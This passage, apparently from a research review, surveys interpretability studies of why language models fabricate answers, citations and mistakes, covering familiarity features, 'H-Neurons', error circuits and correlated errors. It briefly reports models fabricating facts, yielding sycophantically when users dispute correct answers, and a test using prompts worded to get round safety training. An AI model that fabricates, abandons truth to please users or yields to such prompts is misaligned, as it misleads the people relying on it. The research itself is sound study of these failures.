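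Repairs to the pathways may not carry over to a later version of the model. For low anchors, the top 5% of connections in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B recovered 92% of the anchor's effect. When Owusu and colleagues instead used the connections ranked highest in the instruction-tuned version, the figure fell to 29%.

Researchers could test whether Llama's Bible-verse neurons are defective, or work correctly but fire in the wrong context, by suppressing them during both decimal and verse comparisons. If the neurons work correctly but fire in the wrong context, accuracy should rise on decimals and fall on verses. If they are defective, accuracy on verses should not fall much and might rise.

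## Familiar names, made-up answers and the neurons that predict them

A familiar name can mislead a model much as a familiar number can. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that activate when the model recognises a name and make it more likely to answer questions about that name. If the model recognises the name but lacks the requested fact, it may make up an answer.

### Refusing by default

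When a prompt lacks the usual markers of a conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball", although it has no information about such a person. Training on next-token prediction encourages guesses like this because the name of a sport is likely to come next. But when a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could not find a sports figure with that name.

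The attribution graph for this apology includes a group of "can't answer" features. These receive input from features that are active in almost any conversation with the assistant, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names also push it toward declining. Other features promote the name of a sport, but more weakly.

Michael Jordan's name activates features specific to him, and these activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features. The general features suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". In simplified form:

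input to "can't answer" = default input + input from unfamiliar names − suppression by known entities and answers

Some of the same features affect questions about research papers. When a user asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model declined. When asked about one by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. For the Karpathy question, several of the "known" features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly, and suppressed the "can't answer" features.

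Lindsey and colleagues then altered the "known" features in all four cases:

| Question | Normal answer | Change to the "known" features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Activate | Names an apparently random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Suppress | Sometimes replies "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Activate | Makes up an answer |
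| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper by others | Suppress strongly | Declines |

The model made up the Karpathy answer without any intervention, and suppressing the features stopped it. Since the researchers had found these features with a question about basketball, this is good evidence that questions about sport and research papers share a component. The features let an answer through but don't determine what it is. The sport the model gave for Batkin was apparently random, whereas the paper it gave for Karpathy was a reasonable guess from his field. The features worked correctly, since Karpathy's name is familiar to the model. The error occurs when the model goes from recognising a name to answering whatever the question asks about it.

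Some results did not fit this account. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. Changing an answer also tended to require altering the features by much more than their normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They traced just one natural fabrication, so it is unclear how many others begin this way.

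### Players, films, songs and cities

Earlier work on Google's open Gemma 2 models had found similar features for a wider range of subjects. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for features that distinguish the two groups, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split a model's activity into features. Each feature received a score:

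separation = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

To find a feature for known names, the researchers took each feature's lowest score across the four types of name (players, films, songs and cities) and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. They chose a feature for unknown names in the same way. The "known" feature responds to LeBron James, San Francisco and the film *12 Angry Men*. The "unknown" feature responds to the invented player Wilson Brown and the invented film "20 Angry Men". This procedure favours features that respond to all four types, but it would have found nothing useful if the model had only separate features for each type.

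Adding the "unknown" feature to the activity of Gemma 2 2B made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Adding the "known" feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, but on average it reduced refusals only slightly. Preventing the model from writing along the "unknown" direction reduced refusals much more. The steering was again strong, at about twice the length of the residual stream. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

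Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base version of Gemma, which has had no training as an assistant, yet they control refusals in the chat version. Training to decline therefore seems to have reused an existing signal for familiarity. The "unknown" feature also disrupts attention heads that normally carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt, so the same signal may affect both whether the model answers and whether it retrieves the facts it needs.

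### Answering by default

Other models may answer unless something prompts them to decline. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, 784 factual questions. The model got 30% right and 51% wrong, and declined the other 19%. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after the assumed end of its training data. It declined none of the questions about obscure earlier facts, although it got two thirds of them wrong. The mention of a recent year seems to prompt refusals more than a lack of knowledge does.

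Kazei then steered the model along a direction that distinguishes refusals from wrong answers. A push almost as large as the model's own activity made 97% of 30 wrong answers begin with words typical of a refusal, such as "As of", but only 30% became refusals. Making the model start with those words, without steering, had about the same effect. A stronger push in the opposite direction turned 77% of 30 refusals into wrong answers and left nearly all of 30 correct answers correct. The direction thus controls how an answer begins but doesn't supply or remove the fact.

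Among 32,768 learned features, Kazei found one that produces the opening of a refusal but none that marks a made-up answer. The features accounted for only about half of the variation in the model's activity, so the search could have missed a feature that marks made-up answers. Kazei describes a fabrication in this model as an ordinary attempt to answer without the necessary fact.

Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude 3.5 Haiku. It declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it didn't answer correctly. Kazei suggests that the default depends on training after pre-training. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and Kazei found no equivalent step in the published description of Qwen3.

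### Which parts of a reference are wrong

A reference contains several facts about one paper, which makes it a useful test of whether fabrications have a common source. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages and asked models to supply it without searching the web. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it also declined 52.1% of the time. Among the references it did supply, the share of fabrications was

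0.102 / (1 − 0.521) ≈ 21%

Models also made mistakes about real papers. In 7,581 responses, the title and at least one identifier matched a real paper. The journal was correct in 97.1% of these and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was correct in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, usually the first author was right and the coauthors were invented.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes two earlier findings about familiarity. Walters and Wilder found that fabricated references often attached real authors to made-up titles, which would be consistent with a familiar name prompting the model to guess. Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o fabricated 28–29% of references on less familiar disorders, such as body dysmorphic disorder, but only 6% on major depression. Familiarity with a subject therefore often goes with better answers, but it becomes a problem when the model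 recognises a name or topic but can't recall the details.

A simpler possible explanation for the weakness with coauthors is that a model has to recall each name separately, whereas it can sometimes calculate a year, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does from a volume number of *Polymer*. Topaz and colleagues looked only at the models' answers and caution that their findings do not establish a shared mechanism.

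In *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), Chen, Quan and colleagues checked 108,000 references that nine open models had written from memory on topics in computer science. Author names were again the field most often wrong. When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had to list 15 references at once, it got the authors right in 13.1% of them, the journal or conference in 38.6%, the title in 40.2%, the year in 40.6% and the digital identifier (DOI) in 53.5%. Neither study scored volume or page numbers, so they can't show whether references with the wrong year also tend to have the wrong volume.

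The published figures do allow a rough check of whether the other fields fail together. If the five fields in the Qwen references were independent, the whole reference would be right in

0.131 × 0.386 × 0.402 × 0.406 × 0.535 ≈ 0.4%

of cases. The actual figure was 8.0%. This doesn't require a shared faulty component, because a paper that doesn't exist has no correct authors or year.

The biomedical references to real papers avoid that problem. If references that name no individual author count as wrong, the author list was right in 51.0% of them. Independent errors would then make the journal, year and authors all correct in

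0.971 × 0.958 × 0.510 ≈ 47.4%

of references, compared with the actual 48.3%. Once a model had identified a real paper, errors in the authors had little connection with errors in the journal or year. The figures combine 26 models, and differences in ability between them could account for some of the small excess.

### Looking for the source of wrong citations

Chen and colleagues also looked inside Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for signs of errors. For each field of a reference, they trained a simple classifier that reads the model's activity on that field and gives a higher score when the field is more likely to be wrong. They measured each classifier's performance with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong item scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one.

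Suppose three wrong items score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a wrong item with a correct one. The wrong item scores higher in seven of them, so

AUROC = 7 / 9 ≈ 0.78

A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the classifier tends to rank items the wrong way round. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't require choosing a cut-off above which an item counts as wrong.

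Chen and colleagues tested each classifier on its own field and got AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.92. On other fields, AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.59, close to guessing. They conclude that the model represents errors in each field differently. But names and years are very different kinds of text, so a classifier trained only on names may fail on years even if the model also has a general signal for fabrication.

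They then identified neurons whose activity predicts errors in a particular field of a reference, including 224 for titles and 78 for authors, and changed those neurons' activity while the model wrote references. The table shows the percentage of references in which each field was correct.

| Change | Title | Authors | Year | Venue | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 17.5% | 48.5% | 41.2% | 54.6% |
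| Title neurons off | 82.8% | 20.2% | 54.5% | 41.4% | 55.6% |
| Author neurons off | 69.1% | 23.7% | 45.4% | 43.3% | 58.8% |
| Title neurons multiplied by 4 | 4.7% | 0.0% | 10.6% | 8.2% | 2.4% |
| Author neurons multiplied by 4 | 70.2% | 8.5% | 33.0% | 24.5% | 41.5% |
| Random neurons off | 59.9% | 15.3% | 40.8% | 35.2% | 49.1% |

Amplifying the title neurons severely reduced the scores for every field, which is unsurprising because the other fields can hardly be right once the title is made up. Amplifying the author neurons had little effect on the title, but the scores for year and venue each fell by more than 15 points, a larger drop than for the authors. Those neurons may affect several fields, or wrong authors may lead the model to a wrong year and venue later in the same reference.

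Switching neurons off gave weaker evidence. It raised accuracy for titles and authors by about 6 points, but that is about six references in a sample of roughly 100. Switching off the year and venue neurons slightly reduced accuracy for years and venues. Of the studies that report errors by field, this one comes closest to tying fabricated references to particular components. Its results suggest mostly separate groups of neurons with some shared effects, and it doesn't test whether those neurons contribute to fabrications outside citations.

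### A few neurons that predict false answers

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the broader claim that a tiny group of neurons predicts false answers on many subjects and also makes a model more willing to go along with its user.

To find the neurons, they asked each model general-knowledge questions from a set called TriviaQA, ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without admitting ignorance. For every neuron, they measured its contribution to its MLP block:

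contribution = length of what the neuron adds / length of what the whole block adds

They averaged each neuron's contribution over the words that contain the answer, such as a name or date, and trained a classifier to predict false answers from a weighted sum of these averages. They used the other words in each response as further negative examples so that the classifier would not select neurons that are active throughout. They trained it with L1 regularisation, which penalises the total absolute size of the weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-Neurons ("H" for hallucination).

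The classifiers used at most 0.035% of a model's neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, the reported proportion comes to about nine neurons out of 459,000. The table compares the classifiers' accuracy with that of classifiers using the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | General knowledge: random / H-Neurons | Biomedicine: random / H-Neurons | Non-existent things: random / H-Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
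| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 61.7% / 78.4% | 59.4% / 75.5% | 80.9% / 91.1% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 61.1% / 81.0% | 52.8% / 69.5% | 57.4% / 86.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.0% / 76.9% | 56.0% / 71.0% | 56.9% / 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2% / 83.6% | 61.8% / 72.0% | 58.2% / 95.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1% / 70.1% | 52.9% / 66.0% | 50.6% / 43.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.4% / 82.7% | 66.9% / 74.3% | 69.6% / 96.7% |

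The last column uses questions about invented things, such as who makes a medicine called "volor pri octacap". On these questions, the H-Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B did worse than random neurons, although Gao and colleagues write that H-Neurons beat random ones in every model and setting. The exception matters because answers about things that don't exist are the clearest fabrications in the study. In the other five models, classifiers trained only on general knowledge predicted these fabrications well.

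Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and ran four tests:

- **False premises.** The model faces questions such as one about cats' feathers, and should point out the mistake.
- **Misleading context.** The prompt contains false information, for instance about Marie Curie, and the test records whether the model's answer follows it.
- **Sycophancy.** A user disputes a correct answer, and the test records whether the model abandons it.
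- **Harmful requests.** The prompts combine forbidden questions with wording designed to get round safety training.

Amplifying the neurons generally made models more compliant on all four tests, and suppressing them made models less compliant. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of the scaling factor, tripling the neurons' activity raises compliance by about 5 or 6 points. Some models did not follow a steady trend. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, sycophancy rose at first and then fell.

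Gao and colleagues interpret the neurons as encoding "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, making up an answer is one way of giving users what they asked for. But the four tests don't measure this tendency equally well. In the misleading-context test, the prompt includes an instruction to answer from the information provided, so a model that relies on the misleading information is partly following instructions.

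The classifiers also worked on the base versions of the models, and assistant training changed the H-Neurons less than most other neurons. The tendency to guess therefore seems to arise in pre-training, as the "Pickleball" completion suggests.

### Do the neurons work on other subjects?

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained similar classifiers in six domains, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and tested each classifier on all six domains. On average, a classifier ranked a wrong answer above a correct one 78% of the time within its own domain (AUROC 0.783) and 56% of the time in other domains (AUROC 0.563). They conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different groups of neurons.

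But three of the six domains don't really test for fabrication. In one, the model labels a sentence of financial news as positive, negative or neutral. In another it makes moral judgements, and in the third it decides whether code has a security flaw. The study counts every wrong label as a hallucination. A model that calls a positive sentence neutral has misclassified it without making up a fact, so there's little reason to expect the same neurons to predict both misclassification and fabrication.

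This may also explain some of the strangest results. In one model, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of only 0.210 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that neurons which predict errors in one domain predict correct answers in another. But there are only two possible labels, so a classifier could have learned which label the model tends to give wrongly, and that label might be correct more often in the other domain.

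The gap remains without the three doubtful domains. In general knowledge, law and school science, the average is 0.82 within a domain and 0.62 across domains. Law and science transferred best to each other, at about 0.7, which Vaddi and Vaddi attribute to shared logical reasoning. But both are multiple-choice tests, while the general-knowledge questions are open-ended, so answer format could account for part of the pattern.

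In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues used three sets of open questions, on general knowledge, biomedicine and things people search for on the web. In Gemma 3 4B, classifiers transferred better between these sets:

| Test | AUROC on the same question set | AUROC on other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Vaddi and Vaddi, all six domains | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi, general knowledge, law and science only | 0.82 | 0.62 |
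| Cavus and colleagues, three sets of open questions | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The comparison is approximate because the studies used different models and slightly different methods. But it suggests that Vaddi and Vaddi's headline result understates how well a signal for false answers carries over from one factual subject to another.

Cavus and colleagues also tested whether the selected neurons are special. Across the three question sets they selected 22 neurons, and 19 of them had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the method had left out. A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose that two neurons always have the same activity and that the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on them. The L1 penalty is the same however the classifier divides the weight:

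1 + 0 = 0.5 + 0.5

If the neurons are only nearly identical, small random differences in the data determine which one L1 selection keeps. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, favours an even split because 0.5² + 0.5² is half of 1² + 0². When Cavus and colleagues switched to L2, at most a quarter of the original neurons were still top-ranked. Repeating the L1 selection on resampled data also gave sets that overlapped only moderately, with an average Jaccard index of 0.45 to 0.69.

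No neuron appeared in the selections for all three question sets. But if many neurons carry the same signal, different selections can still capture it, which would explain why the classifiers transferred. The H-Neurons are better understood as samples from a larger group than as the place where fabrication happens.

The neurons' causal effects were small. Switching off nine H-Neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered accuracy on general knowledge from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so the H-Neurons' additional effect was only about one point. In MedGemma, a medical version of the model, switching off seven H-Neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions by 0.9 points.

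These effects are odd, because removing neurons that cause false answers should not make answers less accurate. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as incorrect, so more frequent refusals may explain the lower accuracy, but their results don't separate refusals from false answers. Vaddi and Vaddi also switched off H-Neurons in three models, and the rate of wrong answers changed by 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither result contradicts the effects on compliance that Gao and colleagues measured, since a neuron could make a model more compliant without making its factual answers less accurate. But both results count against the idea that a handful of neurons produces most fabrications.

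### False answers built on real associations

Classifiers like these may detect whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge rather than whether its answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Barack Obama. He has strong links with Chicago, so a model may draw on that association and wrongly say that he was born there. A model that says the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland has no such association to draw on.

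To separate the two kinds of false answer, the researchers blocked LLaMA-3-8B from passing information about the person or thing the prompt was about to the end of the prompt. They labelled a false answer "associated" if this changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. This gave 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated false answers.

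A classifier that read the activity at the last token distinguished unassociated false answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.93, but the AUROC for associated false answers was 0.69. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer distinguished the associated ones at about chance level, with an AUROC of 0.49. The internal activity for associated false answers closely resembled that for correct answers, even in parts of the model that Cheang and colleagues had not used to label the answers.

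They then trained the model to decline. In one version, they paired 1,000 unassociated false answers with refusals, and in another they did the same with 1,000 associated ones. Both versions also trained on 1,000 correct answers that the model was meant to keep. On new questions, the first version declined

- 82% of those that had led to unassociated false answers,
- 28% of those that had led to associated false answers, and
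- 29.5% of those that it had previously answered correctly.

Training on unassociated false answers thus generalized well to others of the same kind. However, the model was no more likely to refuse questions that had produced associated false answers than questions it had answered correctly, so the training gave it no useful ability to distinguish the two. Training directly on associated false answers worked little better; the model refused 33% of new associated cases and 23.5% of unassociated ones.

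The paper wrongly credited to Karpathy looks like an associated false answer, since his name is strongly linked to deep learning. Lindsey and colleagues could make the model decline to answer by suppressing its "known" features, but the same change can disturb a correct answer about Michael Jordan. A familiarity signal can't distinguish the false answer from the correct one if both names are familiar.

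### How general the shared part is

The best evidence that different fabrications share a component concerns the decision to answer. This component covers at least sport and research papers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and players, films, songs and cities in Gemma 2. The false content seems to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of Karpathy's field or the usual form of an author's name. This would explain why a model can identify a real paper, give the right year and still invent the coauthors. In Qwen3-1.7B, even the decision to answer may need no special signal, because the model attempts most questions.

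The signals that predict false answers are also fairly general, mainly when the model has little to recall. Cheang and colleagues divided their questions into three groups by page views for the subject's Wikipedia article. For the least popular subjects, 94% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers were unassociated false answers and 1% were associated ones. For the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%. Even if one shared signal covered every unassociated false answer, it would account for 99% of the false answers about the least popular subjects but only 71% of those about the most popular.

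## Whether failures on different questions occur together

To find out whether a model fails on several subjects at the same time, a researcher has to record which questions it gets wrong together. A signal that predicts false answers on those subjects isn't enough. Ali recorded these failures without looking inside the models, starting from the prediction that if several questions need the same piece of knowledge, a model should tend to get all of them right or all of them wrong.

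### The eigenvalue test

Ali arranged the answers in a table with one column per question. Each row represents one pass of a model through all the questions or, in a separate test, one model. A cell contains 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the tests on a single model, Ali kept only questions that the model answered correctly on 5% to 95% of passes, since results on the others hardly vary.

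The next step is to calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. Most of these correlations are too noisy to interpret individually. With 100 passes, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 1/√100, or 0.1. Ali therefore pooled them using the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. The largest eigenvalue measures how much of the variation follows a single pattern, such as a group of questions that succeed and fail together. If all n questions have the same correlation κ with one another, then

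largest eigenvalue = 1 + (n − 1) × κ

For independent questions κ is 0 and the eigenvalue is 1. A correlation of only 0.025 among 173 questions raises it to 5.3.

In real data, chance correlations push the largest eigenvalue above 1 even if the questions are independent. A result by the mathematicians Marchenko and Pastur gives the approximate limit:

edge = (1 + √γ)², where γ = number of questions / number of passes

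Llama-3-8B had 173 suitable questions and 100 passes, so γ is 1.73 and

edge = (1 + 1.315)² ≈ 5.36

An eigenvalue above the edge is evidence that some questions fail together. The largest eigenvalue in this run was 4.97. A true correlation of 0.025 would still be detectable, because noise would raise the measured eigenvalue well above 5.3. Ali also compared each run with 1,000 simulated tables that had the same success rates but independent answers.

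### Shared seeds and shared prompts

Ali carried out 12 runs in which every answer had its own random seed. The runs covered five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions: MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in many subjects), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible ending to a passage) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). No run had an eigenvalue above the edge. Questions on the same subject were no more correlated than other questions, with average correlations of −0.018 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.002 in Llama-3-8B.

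In three further runs, all the questions in a pass shared either a seed or a set of five worked examples. These runs did show structure:

| Run on MMLU | Questions | Edge | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, independent | 173 | 5.36 | 4.97 |
| Llama-3-8B, shared examples | 264 | 6.89 | 11.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, independent | 43 | 2.74 | 2.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, shared examples | 93 | 3.86 | 4.77 |
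| Qwen2.5-7B, shared seed | 41 | 2.69 | 10.00 |

With a shared seed, the random numbers may make the model choose the letter B more often throughout a pass. This raises its accuracy on questions whose answer is B and lowers it on the rest. The gains and losses roughly cancel, so the total score looks normal. With shared examples, Llama-3-8B tended to copy the examples' answer letters. Qwen2.5-7B did not, but its results were still more alike on passes that shared an example.

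All of these runs check the testing procedure rather than the model's knowledge, which is the same on every pass.

### A preference for one letter

Comparing different models allows knowledge to vary. Ali gave 500 MMLU questions to 24 models from ten families. To allow for the correlations that general ability produces, Ali compared the results with simulations in which each model has a single level of skill. In the basic version, the chance of a correct answer is

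P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (skill − difficulty)))

where a is how sharply success on that question depends on skill. Other versions allow for guessing.

The largest eigenvalue reflected general skill, as expected. The second largest was 49.9, higher than in 99% of the simulations that allowed for guessing. Ali moved the answer options to different letters to test whether something other than a group of questions that need the same missing knowledge could explain this value.

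If a question belongs to the group because of its content, it should stay in the group when its correct answer moves from B to C. If it belongs because of the answer's letter, it should now behave like the questions whose answer was originally C. The results supported the letter explanation, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.64 for the letter and −0.06 to 0.16 for the question itself.

Llama-3.2-1B had a large influence on the second eigenvalue. It answered A 81% of the time, so it appeared able to answer questions where A was correct. Without this model, the second eigenvalue fell to 35.0, within the range that a single skill can produce, although a weaker pattern linked to the answer letters remained.

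Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right with the answer in all four positions. This removes the benefit of guessing a favourite letter, because the chance of four correct guesses is at most

(1/4)⁴ = 1/256

A small excess of structure remained, with p-values of 0.026 and 0.041 under two versions of the single-skill model. After Ali corrected for the test's tendency to give false alarms, the p-values ranged from 0.017 to 0.057. The excess was no longer significant when Ali removed one model from each of two near-duplicate pairs (Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, and Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B). Removing only Llama-3.2-1B also made it non-significant, as did dropping the 217 questions to which at least one model gave an unreadable reply.

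### What the test can miss

The eigenvalue test works well for weak correlations across many questions but poorly for small groups. Ali simulated a group of nine questions with correlations of about 0.1. The corresponding eigenvalue is only

1 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.8

Among 173 questions, the test detected such a group in about 11% of simulations, barely above its false-alarm rate of 8.3%. The comparison across models also often missed weaker effects. It usually detected a second skill that affected 125 science and mathematics questions as strongly as general skill did, but it detected the second skill only about a fifth of the time when its effect was half as strong.

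A narrow component could easily fall below these limits. For example, only three or four of 173 random sums would depend on the lookup feature for 6 + 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ali's questions came from general benchmarks, and no one knows which of them rely on the same components.

Ali's results are therefore a strong reason not to treat clustered errors as proof of missing knowledge, since seeds, examples and letter preferences can all produce them. The results are weak evidence against shared faults, because they would probably have revealed a broad fault that separated these 24 models as strongly as general skill does, but would not have revealed a fault in one lookup feature.

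### When different models make the same mistake

Much of the research on correlated errors examines whether different models fail on the same questions. In Ali's table, that means comparing rows instead of columns, and the two comparisons can give very different results. If every model gets question 1 wrong and question 2 right, the models' errors match perfectly, but the correlation between the questions can't be measured because each question has the same result for every model.

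The main evidence on errors shared between models comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They examined pairs of models on questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option:

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
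| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both missed.

In Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, the question is how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

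both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

One study used simple readouts of the activity of 15 open models and found that the models' errors on false claims had an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between families. At these correlations, two models that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 9.8% of the claims if they were from the same family and 8.2% if they were from different families. The measured average rates of shared errors were 9.8% and 8.9%, and with another type of readout the rate was slightly higher between families. Choosing a more accurate model may therefore reduce shared errors more than choosing one from a different family.

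Models also share errors when they estimate quantities. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares repeated estimates from the same model with estimates from different models. Once each question's average error was removed, repeated estimates from one model were almost uncorrelated (−0.010 to 0.032). But different models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.67, using measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Similar training text, misleading questions or mistakes in the answer key could explain this, although apparent mistakes in the key accounted for little of the error.

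None of these results show that a model's errors on sums and months occur together. The formula for two models both being wrong also applies to two tasks, with p₁ and p₂ as their failure rates, but ρ must then be calculated from variation between copies of a model or across some other suitable set of cases.

### Weakly active task heads

Other researchers start with a component and check what happens to it when the model gives a wrong answer. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* examines attention heads whose output can be translated into words that describe the task. For the prompt "The capital city of Japan is", some of these heads give "cities", and other heads, called retrieval heads, then supply "Tokyo".

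In tests on 17 simple tasks, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the task heads, and activated them more strongly, than prompts that led to incorrect answers. With more worked examples in the prompt, accuracy rose along with the number or strength of active task heads in 14 of the 17 tasks.

To test whether weak activity causes errors, researchers took the heads' average activity on successful prompts, amplified it and copied it into failing prompts. This corrected some answers, and more of the retrieval heads produced the right word. Averaging over prompts should preserve information about the task but not about any particular answer, so copying the answer itself is unlikely to explain the corrections.

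In one failure, the prompt gave the examples "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea", followed by "Bluesmobile". The task was to name the product's maker, so the answer should have been "Dodge", but the model answered "America". North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country, so the example fit both tasks. Ambiguous examples like this weakened the attention heads for naming a maker and strengthened those for naming a country.

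This is good evidence that a shared component can contribute to failures across different wordings of one task. It doesn't extend to unrelated tasks, which often use different heads or use the same head differently. For example, one head in layer 16 gives "cities" when the model has to name a capital and "companies" when it has to name a manufacturer. Copying activity from prompts about currencies also helped the model name capitals much less than copying activity from other prompts about capitals. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) notes that a shared head may respond to different facts in different tasks and affect later components differently. Weak activity on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict failures on another.

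### Circuits that sustain errors

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, looked for components that make answers worse. They define an error circuit as a small set of units whose removal corrects a model's mistakes while preserving its correct answers. Each unit is one row of a weight matrix in an MLP block.

To find them, Liu and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and trained a mask that switches rows off. They first trained the mask so that the masked model favoured corrected versions of wrong answers, then refined it by rewarding the model for good answers of its own. Finally, they switched back on any rows that did not need to be off.

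They did this separately for five types of mathematical error in Qwen3-8B and five in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 100 problems of each type. They then reworded the problems and switched off the same circuits without searching again. The table shows average accuracy over the five types.

| Model | Original: before / after | Reworded: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.8% / 89.0% | 9.8% / 24.8% |
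| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.6% / 94.2% | 28.6% / 74.8% |

Accuracy on the reworded problems rose for all ten types, by 8 to 66 percentage points. In a control on four of the types, the researchers applied the same training starting from ten random sets of rows of the same size. Average accuracy was at most 13.5%, compared with 90–95% for the error circuits, so it matters which rows are switched off.

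The results on reworded problems are less conclusive than they look because the rewording kept the names, numbers and final answers, and the accuracy figures include problems used in the search for circuits. Each circuit in Llama covers 0.60–0.74% of the rows, or at least 6,000 rows, and a mask of that size could learn to favour some of the specific answers. Testing the circuits on problems of the same type with new numbers would help rule this out.

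Liu and colleagues also studied medical questions, but they found the medical circuits in a separate search and did not test whether switching off a mathematical circuit corrects medical answers. Retraining only the rows in Qwen's medical circuit raised the model's accuracy on school mathematics from 80% to 86%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same medical data raised it to 85%, so the improvement probably had little to do with that particular circuit.

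The activity swaps by Naganna and colleagues have the same limitation, since each repair stayed within the same computation. These studies show that a component can contribute to many failures of a similar kind, but none tests whether a naturally occurring fault makes unrelated tasks fail together.

### A decisive experiment

A better test would start with tasks already known to share neurons, then examine many copies of a model in which those neurons may have changed. In a useful precedent, *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) fine-tuned copies of the OLMo models on 85 tasks, one per copy, and measured how much worse each copy became at predicting about 140,000 documents from the original training data.

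They arranged the results in a table of tasks and documents and approximated it with a few simple patterns:

forgetting of document j after task i ≈ α₁ᵢβ₁ⱼ + α₂ᵢβ₂ⱼ + α₃ᵢβ₃ⱼ

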